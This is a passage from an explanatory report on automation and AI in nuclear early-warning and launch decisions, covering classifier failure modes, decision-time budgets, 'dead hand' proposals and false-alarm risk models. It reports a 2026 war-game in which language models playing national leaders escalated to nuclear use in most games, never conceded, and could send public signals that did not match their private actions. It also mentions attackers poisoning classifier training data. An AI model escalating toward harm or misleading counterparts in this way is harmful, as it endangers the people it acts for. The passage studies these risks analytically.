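The classifier might also have given its answer a very high confidence score. In many classifiers, the score becomes more extreme the farther an event lies from the learned boundary. With logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, an event twice as far from the boundary as one that scores 0.99 will score 0.9999, even if the training data contained nothing like it. Engineers can add a separate check that flags unfamiliar events for a person to examine. But a real nuclear attack would also be unfamiliar, so an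 officer could not use the flag to decide whether to believe the alert.

An adversary might create unfamiliar conditions to hide an attack or cause a false alarm. According to the workshop report, changes too small for a person to notice can fool an AI system, and attackers can corrupt its training data. Hays adds that attackers might manipulate data that allies share.

An attacker can fool a fixed rule too, as in Turner's example of staying just below the threshold. But its designers can calculate what would get past it, while the designers of a trained classifier have to search for weak points and may miss some. Fooling a warning system is also difficult for the attacker, who must change what satellites and radars physically measure or break into protected networks, with little chance to practise against the real software.

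### Two sensors, one training set

Machine learning could weaken the protection of dual phenomenology without any change to the sensors. Suppose engineers train one classifier on infrared data and another on radar data, but use the same simulator and list of past events for both. If the list contains no large research rocket heading towards the North Pole, both classifiers may mistake one for a missile, as the Russian radar crew reportedly did in 1995. The second classifier's agreement would then add little evidence of an attack.

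A single model could also take in both kinds of data and produce one score. This may be more accurate than two separate classifiers, because faint evidence from each sensor can add up. But officers who see only the combined score can't tell when the sensors disagree. That kind of disagreement helped officers dismiss the false missile counts of June 1980.

More capable models do not solve this problem, because two command posts that run the same model on the same data will still agree on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

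### How retraining can move a threshold

Engineers have to retrain a classifier from time to time, for example when a new missile enters service. Retraining can change the score of every event, so the same cut-off may produce a different number of alerts.

In the earlier bell-curve example, a cut-off of 3 gave false alarms on 0.13 per cent of harmless events. If retraining raises the scores of harmless events by half a point, the rate rises to 0.62 per cent, nearly five times as high. The official threshold is still 3, and an operator would have no obvious reason to treat alerts differently.

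The Joint Chiefs knew they had revised the criteria for a Missile Display Conference, and Marsh could account for the revision when she compared the yearly counts. A change caused by retraining might go unnoticed unless someone checked for it. Engineers can check by running the old and new versions of the classifier on the same archive of past events, then reset the cut-off to restore the old false-alarm rate. They can use only simulations to compare how often the two versions would miss an attack.

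### Where machine learning could help

The imbalance in the data is also the best argument for machine learning. Engineers can use thousands of recordings of harmless events to train a classifier to recognise them very well, and harmless events caused several of the worst false alarms. Hays reports, without giving results, that developers are exploring AI to separate real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories among clutter.

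A classifier might also rule out test launches as threats sooner. In March 1980, a model trained on earlier launches from the same area could have estimated the missile's likely type and burn time, and so given more weight to the usual target area in Kamchatka. That might have spared the officers a Threat Assessment Conference. But such a model could be slow to identify the first missile from that area that was actually heading for Alaska.

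Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from different sensors faster, reducing false alarms and speeding up confirmation. This is an inference, not the result of tests on a warning system. The time saved also has a physical limit, because software cannot use a radar detection until the missile comes within the radar's range.

Fewer false alarms would still be valuable. Suppose a classifier cut false alarms from the first sensor in the earlier table from one a year to one every ten years, without missing more attacks. The chance that a single alert was real would then rise about tenfold in calm times, to 1 per cent, and to about 50 per cent in a crisis. But a single alert would still be nowhere near enough to justify a launch.

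### What is known about actual use

Public sources mostly describe today's American warning software as rule-based. Mishra and Reiner, citing Chernavskikh's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2024), write that missile warning systems use rule-based AI to identify launches and trajectories, then send the results to human operators to validate. The workshop report likewise says that the United States uses "classic AI" to combine early-warning data, and adds that it is "likely exploring" machine learning. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command control and communications* (2024) also describes the current models as rule-based, and warns that deep learning would bring "a significantly different and larger set of challenges".

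One possible exception is Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture. Mishra and Reiner present it as an example of machine learning that supports early warning. Their source is a 2021 news report, and they don't say whether Pathfinder is used to help decide whether a missile attack is under way.

Saltini and colleagues go further and think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI into NC3 has already begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the government's nuclear laboratories. But those laboratories design and maintain weapons and don't run the warning system, so the partnerships are weak evidence of how NORAD classifies an alert.

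US Strategic Command has become much more open about wanting AI. Mishra and Reiner note that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told Congress that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Taken literally, "informing" would cover classifying an alert, though Cotton did not say what the human would do. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has spoken of a "profound, possibly existential advantage" for the first nation to use AI responsibly for tasks including sensing and command.

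The Pentagon's efforts seem to lag behind these statements. In June, two years after they first wrote about the question, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some projects continued, such as cybersecurity for NC3. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought that much of the American system was too outdated to run current AI, and they knew of no agreed American guidance for judging proposals to add it.

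Outside advice on how to integrate AI into NC3 is still incomplete. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs and Working Group Experts* introduced the members of four groups that will make recommendations.

On this evidence, fixed rules probably still do most of the alert classification in the American system, and machine learning may already support them in places. But the evidence is thin, because the details are secret and several public accounts rely on the same few statements.

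### Language models as national leaders

In the best-known AI experiment on nuclear crises from 2026, three large language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers but did not classify alerts (Payne, 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

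On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose at the same time, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. It showed the opponent the action but did not indicate that it was accidental.

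At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. A model's move reached the highest level, all-out nuclear war, three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two were accidents in which the program raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

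Deadlines seemed to strongly affect how GPT-5.2 played. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models, but with one, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's, because the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

The design probably encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, and in some scenarios the players were told that backing down would cost them allies or that their opportunity would not return. No people played the same games, so the results can't show whether human players would have been more restrained. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. All three developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. *The Nuclear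 Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) tests frontier models on proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

Payne's experiment tested the choices models made as a simulated leader. The models received no sensor data and never had to decide whether a reported attack was real, so the results are more relevant to software that might recommend a response to the president than to software that classifies alerts. Anyone considering a model for that advisory role would need to test it under a deadline, because a model that gives cautious advice in an untimed test might give very different advice with missiles ten minutes away.

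## Does automated escalation shorten the time leaders have to decide?

A leader's decision time runs from the first briefing on an alert to the last moment when crews could still carry out a launch order before impact. Only a leader who is considering launch on warning faces that deadline.

Marsh worked through the arithmetic in her 1985 thesis. She assumed that an ICBM takes 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched missile 12, then subtracted every step that must come before or after the president's choice:

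| Step | ICBM (minutes) | Submarine-launched missile (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites detect the launch | 2 | 2 |
| Computers evaluate it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A second kind of sensor detects the missile | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| NORAD's commander assesses the threat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crews receive and carry out a launch order | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Left for the president | 14 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

The wait for the second sensor depends on the missile's path, because a missile on a low, flat path takes longer to rise into a radar's view. The three minutes allowed for the launch order cover encoding, decoding and checking it, then operating the missiles, if nothing goes wrong. Marsh thought six minutes more realistic, since the crews would also have to cope with "shock, confusion, dismay, denial". If those steps take six minutes, the president has no time to decide how to respond to a submarine-launched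 missile, even if every other step goes as fast as possible.

Marsh then repeated the calculation with the three emergency conferences included. In the fastest ICBM case, they shortened the president's time to decide by only half a minute, because the officers could do most of their conferring while they waited for the missile to rise into the radar's view. In her model, that wait accounts for most of the delay before the president's choice, so removing the officers would save almost no time.

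### Why current estimates are shorter

The usual estimate today is that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service cites this figure, and Lowther and McGiffin (2024) quote it in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* as the president's main difficulty. It is less than half of Marsh's best case for an ICBM, although ICBMs still take about 30 minutes to arrive.

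Much of the gap probably comes from what each estimate counts. Marsh counted all the time left after the NORAD commander's assessment as time for the president to decide. In practice, aides would spend some of it finding the president, connecting the secretary of defense and the head of Strategic Command, and explaining the evidence and the options. Lowther and McGiffin add that the president would be trying to reach a bunker or an aircraft at the same time. If these tasks took between 4 and 11 minutes, Marsh's 14 to 21 minutes would fall to about ten. The figure of more than 20 minutes for Chinese leaders covers all the time from the alert to the impact, without subtracting the time needed to carry out an order.

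The time available also depends on the kind of attack. Marsh described Soviet submarines firing first at Washington, NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, to paralyse the American response before the ICBMs arrived. The ICBMs would take up to half an hour to reach the silos, but a president in Washington might have only a few minutes before losing contact with the silos. Published sources that give a single estimate for "a nuclear attack" rarely explain how it combines these two deadlines.

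One change since 1985 may have given leaders more time to decide. If Blair and Knight-Boyle are right, officers now involve the president before the radar data arrive. By Marsh's other figures, a briefing three minutes after launch would leave 21 to 24 minutes for an ICBM and 3 to 6 minutes for a submarine-launched missile. At first, however, the president would have only satellite evidence.

### The argument that automation shortens deliberation

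Automation doesn't shorten a missile's flight time, so critics of automatic escalation must explain how else it would leave leaders less time to think. Their argument has five premises, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

American officers conferred about 999 possible threats between 1977 and 1983 and screened out all of them before they reached the president. If a rule had sent every one to the president, he would have received nearly three calls a week on average, and about five a week in 1983. No leader could weigh each of them properly, and most would soon stop trying.

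This is good evidence that the filters matter, but it doesn't show that automation would remove them. Software can reject an alert as well as forward it. Officers can also confer while they wait for the radar, which adds so little time that planners have little reason to cut them out. After the false alarms of 1980, the United States added a human step by having NORAD's commander release the warning messages. The clearest example of a possibly skipped filter is in the Soviet system, where an alarm above a secret threshold may have gone straight to the highest levels.

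The next premise is that leaders who are alerted sooner get weaker evidence. By Marsh's figures, when the radar is slow to detect an ICBM, the president can have about 20.5 minutes with a low-confidence assessment or 17.5 minutes with a high-confidence one. In the earlier invented example, a second independent sensor raised the chance that an alert in calm times was real from about 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent, and that improvement is worth more than three extra minutes.

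A president who joins the call after three minutes can still wait for the radar, and will then have the same evidence as one who joins later, with more time to prepare. This argument is convincing for an ICBM, as long as the first report doesn't affect how everyone interprets the second. The crew of the Vincennes kept seeing an F-14 once someone had said "F-14", which is a reason to doubt that condition would hold. The argument may fail completely for a submarine-launched missile. Marsh thought the president might be forced to decide on a low-confidence assessment if no second sensor had detected the missile within nine minutes.

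Critics also worry that protective actions could make a false alarm more convincing. A president who joins a call like the one in June 1980 learns that bomber crews and command aircraft are already moving, which can suggest that others believe the threat is real. An adversary might also notice the movements. If it readied its own forces in response, American intelligence would detect those preparations, which would appear to support the false alarm.

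The evidence for this last step is thin. No Soviet counter-alert during the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 is publicly known. Protective actions can also relieve the pressure to launch. Marsh pointed out that ICBMs pose the hardest choice because a president must "use them or lose them". If the bombers and a command aircraft are safely in the air, the president has less reason to fire the ICBMs before the evidence is complete. Protective actions therefore both create momentum and reduce the need to hurry, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

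The fourth premise is that any minutes saved will go into acting faster. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI argued in June 2025 that military AI outside nuclear systems may shorten decision-making and push commanders to react faster. SIPRI reasoned from other cases and did not test how leaders behave. Lowther and McGiffin offer a more direct example, since they respond to shrinking warning time by proposing to speed up detection, decision and the transmission of orders together.

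An adversary can also take away the saved minutes by moving its missiles closer. Marsh wrote that Soviet submarines stayed under the Arctic ice until the late 1960s, which left American officials some time to confer. By the time she was writing, the submarines regularly patrolled near the American coasts, and their missiles could reach bomber bases and command centers in 4 to 15 minutes. The United States lost this time in roughly the same period that it gained some from the infrared warning satellites of the 1970s.

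A missile that leaves its silo ten minutes before impact escapes as surely as one that leaves twenty minutes before. In a gun battle, by contrast, firing a second earlier may decide who survives. As long as a launch order can be carried out in time, giving it sooner gains nothing, unless the president or the communications might not survive until the deadline. Marsh acknowledged that a high-altitude nuclear explosion could disrupt communications as early as seven minutes after a submarine launch, which would give a commander who expected it a real reason to rush.

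Finally, rivals may respond with automation of their own. In 1983 Anatoly Alexandrov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, announced that the Soviet Union would adopt "a policy of automatic massive retaliation" if the United States deployed new medium-range missiles in Western Europe. He argued that the missiles would cut the time for avoiding a nuclear confrontation from about 30 minutes to between five and seven. His argument shows how having less time can make automation attractive. The United States deployed the missiles, but the Soviet Union apparently did not carry out the threat, and it rejected the fully automatic version of Perimeter.

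SIPRI suggests that China's nuclear build-up is probably in part a response to advanced American conventional weapons, which SIPRI expects to become more autonomous. If so, China would be reacting to the danger of losing its missiles rather than to how quickly American computers sort alerts. SIPRI also expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term. By that reasoning, India, Pakistan and North Korea have more cause to feel rushed than Russia or the United States.

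### The argument that automation adds minutes

The opposing argument is that the time of impact is fixed, so "shorter processing times buy more decision time", as Marsh put it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reviews several writers who hold that AI could make early warning faster and more accurate, which would give leaders longer to consider a response.

Her figures allow a rough estimate of the gain if software cut the time for satellite detection, evaluation and the commander's assessment to zero, which is far more than any real system could do. A president briefed on satellite evidence alone would gain three minutes. One who waited for the radar would gain only half a minute, because the missile would still rise into the radar's view 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. For a submarine-launched missile, the time to decide would increase from 3 minutes to 3.5 in the best case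 and stay at zero in the worst.

Faster classification adds time, but nearly all of it comes before the second sensor has detected anything. Cutting the time to carry out an order from six minutes to three would be more useful to a president who waits for both sensors, because it would add three minutes after both had reported. But it would also leave less time for anyone to stop a mistaken order.

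A better argument for automation is that it could reject false alarms before they reach a leader, as a trained classifier might have done in March 1980. A leader doesn't need time to decide about an alert that officers or software have already dismissed.

Alerts can't always be rejected early, because rejecting one quickly takes evidence, just as confirming one quickly does. False data from a faulty computer are the easiest to reject quickly, because officers or software can immediately check them against the sensor data. A real launch takes longer to assess because the range of possible impact points has to narrow first.

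### Three different quantities

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly address different questions. The time available depends on the missile's flight, the sensors and the launch procedure, and defenders of automation are right that faster software can increase it a little. The critics' best evidence concerns the quality of the information leaders have when their decision time begins, which is worse if they join before the second sensor has reported. A president with 24 minutes and one satellite report may be in a worse position than a president with 17 minutes and two kinds of evidence, unless the first waits for more evidence.

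There is hardly any evidence on how much of the available time leaders would use, because no president has faced a real Missile Attack Conference. Marsh expected officials to hesitate. She wrote that after decades without an attack, they might be unwilling to believe the warning or to authorise a nuclear war at once, and that the United States could lose its missiles because of the delay.

She also saw that delay might be "a blessing in disguise". If the computer predicts an impact in ten minutes and the officers are still conferring after fifteen, there was probably no attack. The false alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted long enough for this test, but leaders who act quickly cannot use it, however much time they have.

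Automated classification therefore does not by itself shorten the time leaders have to decide. Automatic escalation can shorten deliberation if it involves leaders when the evidence is weak and they act before better evidence arrives. SIPRI raises a related concern about software that advises commanders, worrying less that people will be removed than that they will lose the conditions they need to exercise judgement.

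Automating the response would be different, because then the leader would have no decision time after the alert at all.

### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

In the 1980s Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, argued that the United States had already gone that far. With support from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, he sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and asked the court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. A district court dismissed the case in July 1984, and he appealed.

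A transcript of the July 1985 hearing before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit records his definition of launch on warning as any set of procedures under which the United States might fire nuclear missiles in response to an electronically generated warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. The definition applied only in peacetime and did not cover interceptors.

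Johnson argued that launch on warning was unconstitutional because it would start a nuclear war before Congress could declare one, and because it would delegate the president's power as commander-in-chief to a computer. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, accepted that Congress could resolve the first objection by approving the policy. She argued that the second would remain because the president would still be unable to exercise discretion.

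One of the judges restated the theory. If a computer would decide whether to strike, then by setting up the system the president had decided, without Congress, to fight a nuclear war if certain signals arrived. The government's lawyer, John Penrose, replied that military policy was a political question for the president and Congress, and that Congress was paying for whatever capability the military was acquiring. He also said that a missile from a submarine off Washington might land in three minutes, and that the Constitution could not forbid the government to prepare for that. Both sides relied on the lack of time, Johnson to argue that no human could exercise judgement and the government to argue that nobody could wait for Congress.

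The appeals court upheld the dismissal that November without settling the argument. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy and noted that federal courts can't give advisory opinions. In 1988, Circuit Judge Beezer wrote an appeals court opinion on a similar challenge, most likely Johnson's second, in which a California resident complained about the implementation of launch on warning.

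Marsh finished her thesis between the 1984 dismissal and the 1985 hearing. She didn't mention Johnson but answered the same worry, writing that "dependency on computers does not imply control by them". Her reasons were that the warning computers were separate from the launch computers and that trained people judged the data at every step.

Marsh had the stronger argument about who could start a launch. Johnson's lawyer told the court that he didn't intend to prove what orders the military was operating under, and nothing in the public record shows a computer with the power to fire American missiles. But Marsh's own time budget supports a weaker version of Johnson's complaint. With a submarine-launched missile on its way, the president might have zero to three minutes to decide and only a single computer-processed detection to go on. The president could still refuse to launch, but would have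 almost no basis for refusing except general disbelief.

### An American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin want the United States to build the means for automatic retaliation, which Johnson wanted a court to forbid. They first called for an American "dead hand" in 2019 and restated the proposal in 2024, citing the growth of the Chinese and North Korean arsenals and Russia's nuclear threats. They would address the shortage of time by having the president deliberate in advance.

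After an election, the new president would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. A computer system would store these choices and could work in two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster than today's system and, once the president's emergency conference had begun, display the stored response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, select the closest stored response and authorise it. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, hoping to encourage restraint.

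Lowther and McGiffin deny that this would give AI the authority to decide, since the president would have made the choices beforehand. As a safeguard, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on an assessment before the system passed it on, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up.

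The idea behind the manual mode is sensible. Lowther and McGiffin write that presidents don't take part in the regular command exercises, so a president might first consider the options seriously during an attack. Choosing among responses in peacetime could save several minutes and probably improve the choice. The president would have to be willing to rehearse, but no AI is required.

A president can decide in rehearsal how to respond to a real attack, but not whether a particular alert is real. In automatic mode, the algorithms alone would have to determine that. Agreement among them would add little evidence of a real attack if they shared training data or all received the same false input, such as the simulated attack of November 1979. The system would also have to match an unexpected attack to the closest stored scenario, a judgement the president would not have made in advance.

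The shared name "dead hand" is misleading, because the Soviet system, Perimeter, waited for nuclear explosions and kept a crew in the chain, whereas Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode could respond to incoming weapons before any had landed, with nobody in the chain. That would be launch on warning with no time for leaders to decide. Yarynich's argument that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely applies only to a system that waits for nuclear explosions.

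### Automation as a threat

Some governments might want to give up their decision time. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) raises the concern that a state could use automatic launch to make a nuclear threat more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal and a leader could always back down. A computer programmed to launch would not call off the launch unless someone had programmed it to. The state would be acting like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car to show the other driver that he can't swerve.

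They tested the idea in three survey experiments, reported in full in their 2025 paper. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. The warning was vague at first. In a second version, Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used either. Some participants read that he would make the final decision himself, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO strike.

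The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 British participants. They estimated the chance that Russia would carry out its threat to be about 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automatic. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line was 20 per cent with automation and 10.9 per cent without it. Participants also thought an accidental launch was more likely with automation, by over 13 points.

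In that survey, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed this statement for a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to back down was small enough that chance could explain it.

In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom read both versions of the explicit threat. The MPs put the chance of a nuclear launch at 39.1 per cent with automation and 38.5 per cent without, not a meaningful difference. Yet they were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with, or may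 have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

The result for MPs matters most because they are closer to the people who would decide, and it supports only part of the theory. Automating the threat did not raise the MPs' estimate of a launch, as it should have if automation works by making a threat more credible. The shift in their willingness to back down was also small relative to the seven-point scale, at 0.18 points. Making an explicit threat of any kind had a larger effect than automating it.

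The experiments probably show automation at its most persuasive, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the automatic system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that such a system was on without revealing the software, and it would have an incentive to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge both problems and call the effects modest. They think most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch, and they advise NATO countries against it.

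The findings also apply only partly to Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. The surveys concerned a threat in support of an invasion, while an American dead hand would threaten retaliation for a nuclear attack, which is easier to believe even without automation. Automation would therefore add less credibility, but the risk of a false alarm would be the same.

The experiments also did not test automated warning with a human decision at the end. In the scenario, a sensor detection leads directly to a launch, so the only people who deliberate are the NATO leaders considering whether to send the aircraft. Even if they decided against it, a Russian radar could still start a nuclear war by mistaking something else for a strike aircraft.

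## How likely is a false alert to end in a launch?

As far as the public record shows, no false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch, so nobody can count how often one does. Researchers instead estimate the chance of each step that would have to go wrong, then combine the estimates. Engineers assess nuclear power plants and spacecraft in this way, as Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, though he sees significant challenges in applying the method to nuclear deterrence. In its simplest form:

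mistaken launches per year = false alarms per year × share still unresolved when time runs out × share of those in which leaders launch

Public counts of American alarms cover only 1977 to 1983, and the other two quantities are largely guesswork. Four models fill these gaps in very different ways: Bereanu's *Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System* (1983); Marsh's thesis; *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986) by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott; and *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013) by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler.

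| Model | What turns a false alarm into a launch | Data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bereanu | Each side's warning and launch systems trigger the other's | Published reports of random errors in a real warning system | Conditions under which an arms race makes war certain in the end |
| Marsh | Two kinds of sensor give false alarms at the same time | Six Threat Assessment Conferences | At least 19,467 years between launches |
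| Wallace and colleagues | An alarm in a crisis lasts longer than the time to decide | NORAD's data on false alarms | About a 50 per cent chance of such an alarm in a long crisis |
| Barrett and colleagues | An alarm reaches the leader, who decides to launch | NORAD's counts, with ranges for unknown quantities | A median of 0.9 per cent a year |

### Bereanu's loop

Bereanu, a mathematician in Bucharest, argued that software errors are unavoidable and that two rival arsenals gradually become a single stockpile that can set itself off. In the scenario that Marsh attributes to him, an American false alarm launches American missiles, and the Soviet system correctly detects them and launches its own. The argument therefore depends on the first false alarm firing missiles without a human decision, and there is no public evidence that an American alarm could do that.

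Bereanu's claim that war can become certain rests on how repeated risks accumulate. A constant 1 per cent annual chance of war becomes 63 per cent over a century and more than 99 per cent over five centuries. *The Challenge to Change*, a summary of essays by American, Soviet and other scholars, compares this to Russian roulette with a gun that has many chambers. The risk has to persist, however. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. Bereanu expected the arms race to increase the annual risk, because faster missiles and launch sites closer to their targets would make self-activation more likely.

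Two warning systems could more plausibly keep raising each other's alert levels than keep triggering each other's launches. In one of the essays, Boris Raushenbakh argues that two computer systems could provoke an attack even if both worked perfectly. Because of secrecy, neither side knows what the other is doing, so each responds to a possible danger by raising its readiness, which the other then detects. If each response is half as large as the one before, the total is only twice the first response. If each is larger than the last, the alert level keeps rising until someone intervenes.

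Bracken describes a real exchange of this kind in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*. In April 1978, two Soviet submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the aircraft. Soviet sensors apparently detected this, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions. The two sides were clearly reacting to each other, but the reactions died out.

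### Marsh's double alarm

Marsh asked how long the United States could expect to go without an accidental launch if it fired only after two kinds of sensor had reported an attack. She counted six Threat Assessment Conferences in six years, or one serious false alarm a year, and assumed the alarms occurred at random.

Because a launch order takes at least three minutes to carry out, two false alarms would have to overlap by at least that long to end in a launch. For a 30-minute ICBM flight, the second must begin within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of this is 27/525,600, or about 0.000051. With one alarm a year, the expected wait is 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the window is nine minutes and the expected wait is about 58,400 years.

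She considered 19,467 years a minimum because she had counted any two alarms, including two from the same kind of sensor. If satellites and radars each produced half the alarms, half the pairs would involve both kinds of sensor, so the wait would double.

Her conference counts cover seven years. Correcting the rate to six alarms in seven years lengthens the wait to about 26,500 years. The change is large because the calculation uses the alarm rate twice, once for each of the two alarms.

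Because the calculation squares the alarm rate, the result is very sensitive to what counts as an alarm. Officers also held 999 lower-level conferences about possible threats in those years, or 143 a year. If each had been a false alarm lasting as long as Marsh assumed, two would have overlapped about once a year. That estimate is much too pessimistic, because officers settled most of them quickly. Still, her reassuring figure depends on counting only alarms that had already passed one human check.

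If one sensor is enough for a launch, Marsh's minimum wait falls to one year. This assumes that every serious alarm persuades the president, but none of the six serious alarms reached him. Marsh recognised that an alarm would have to last long enough without confirmation to convince a president, so the figure is a lower limit on the wait and a poor forecast.

### What one shared fault does

The long wait for a double alarm also depends on the two sensors failing independently. But real objects set off at least two of the six alarms: a space object in October 1979, according to the National Security Archive, and the Soviet missiles in Odom's memo of March 1980.

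The assumption is weaker when a real object causes the alert, because two kinds of sensor can detect the same object. A satellite and a radar could both have correctly reported the March 1980 missile. The mistake was about where it would land, and a second detection might not have corrected that immediately.

Suppose that in some share of false alarms, whatever deceives the first sensor also deceives the second. At one alarm a year, the expected wait becomes 1/(shared share + 0.000051) years:

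| Share of false alarms with a shared cause | Expected wait for a double alarm |
| --- | --- |
| None | 19,467 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,600 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 950 years |
| 1 in 100 | about 100 years |
| 1 in 10 | about 10 years |

Shared causes become the main danger once they affect more than about one false alarm in 19,500. Six alarms are too few to show that the share is anywhere near that low. Even if none of the six had deceived both kinds of sensor, the true share could be as high as 39 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

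A double alarm would not necessarily lead to a launch. Officers might recognize it as false, as they did within five minutes in March 1980, or the president might refuse to fire. Marsh's calculation leaves out both possibilities, so it overstates the danger at that stage, but it also understates how often a double alarm might occur.

### Alarms in a crisis

Marsh also assumed peacetime. Bracken thought a single failure was very unlikely to cause a war in calm conditions, and less likely in the 1980s than 25 years earlier because the warning system had gained so many checks. He worried about several errors happening at once during a crisis.

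His example is the night of 5 November 1956, when Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal and Soviet forces were suppressing an uprising in Hungary. American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster, a White House aide, reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes.

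Each report had a separate, harmless explanation: the supposed jets were swans, the fighters were an escort for Syria's president and far fewer than reported, the bomber had suffered a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. But because the reports arrived together, they looked like parts of one attack. A calculation that multiplies the chances of separate errors leaves out how people interpret a coincidence when they already expect a war.

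Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the risk in such a period. In their model, a false alarm becomes dangerous if officers cannot resolve it before the deadline for launching. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, and cited evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced into it in a serious crisis. On that assumption, a long crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

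A simplified calculation shows what drives a result like this. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the earlier work, give about 3.5 minutes as the most likely average time to resolve an alarm. For American leaders prepared to launch on warning, they allow about 3.25 minutes to decide about a submarine-launched missile and 20.25 minutes for an ICBM. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, then

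share unresolved = e^(−time to decide / average time to resolve)

This gives a 40 per cent chance that an alarm that looks like a submarine launch will outlast the deadline, and a 0.3 per cent chance for one that looks like an ICBM launch. At the 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21 alarms. If they all looked like ICBM launches, the chance that at least one would outlast the deadline is about 6 per cent. If they all looked like submarine launches, it is almost 100 per cent. The chance reaches 50 per cent if only one alarm in 13 looks like a submarine launch and the rest look like ICBM launches.

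The estimate also depends on when an alert counts as "resolved". In June 1980, officers recognised that the data were false well before the deadline for an ICBM attack, but they closed the incident only after an ICBM would have landed.

The 50 per cent figure is the chance of a sufficiently severe alarm. It equals the chance of war only if leaders always launch on warning.

### Barrett's calm and crisis cases

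Barrett and colleagues replaced fixed assumptions with ranges. Their computer model drew values from those ranges 10,000 times to calculate the chance that the United States or Russia would launch by mistake. They assumed that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 has a zero to 6 per cent chance of occurring each year, most likely 2 per cent, and lasts 13 to 30 days. They took alarm rates from NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983 and treated the Russian system as roughly equivalent to the American one.

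They ran two cases. In "Danger Calm", leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, while in "Safe Calm" they would believe one only during a crisis. The June 2013 preprint gives these annual chances of a mistaken launch:

| | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
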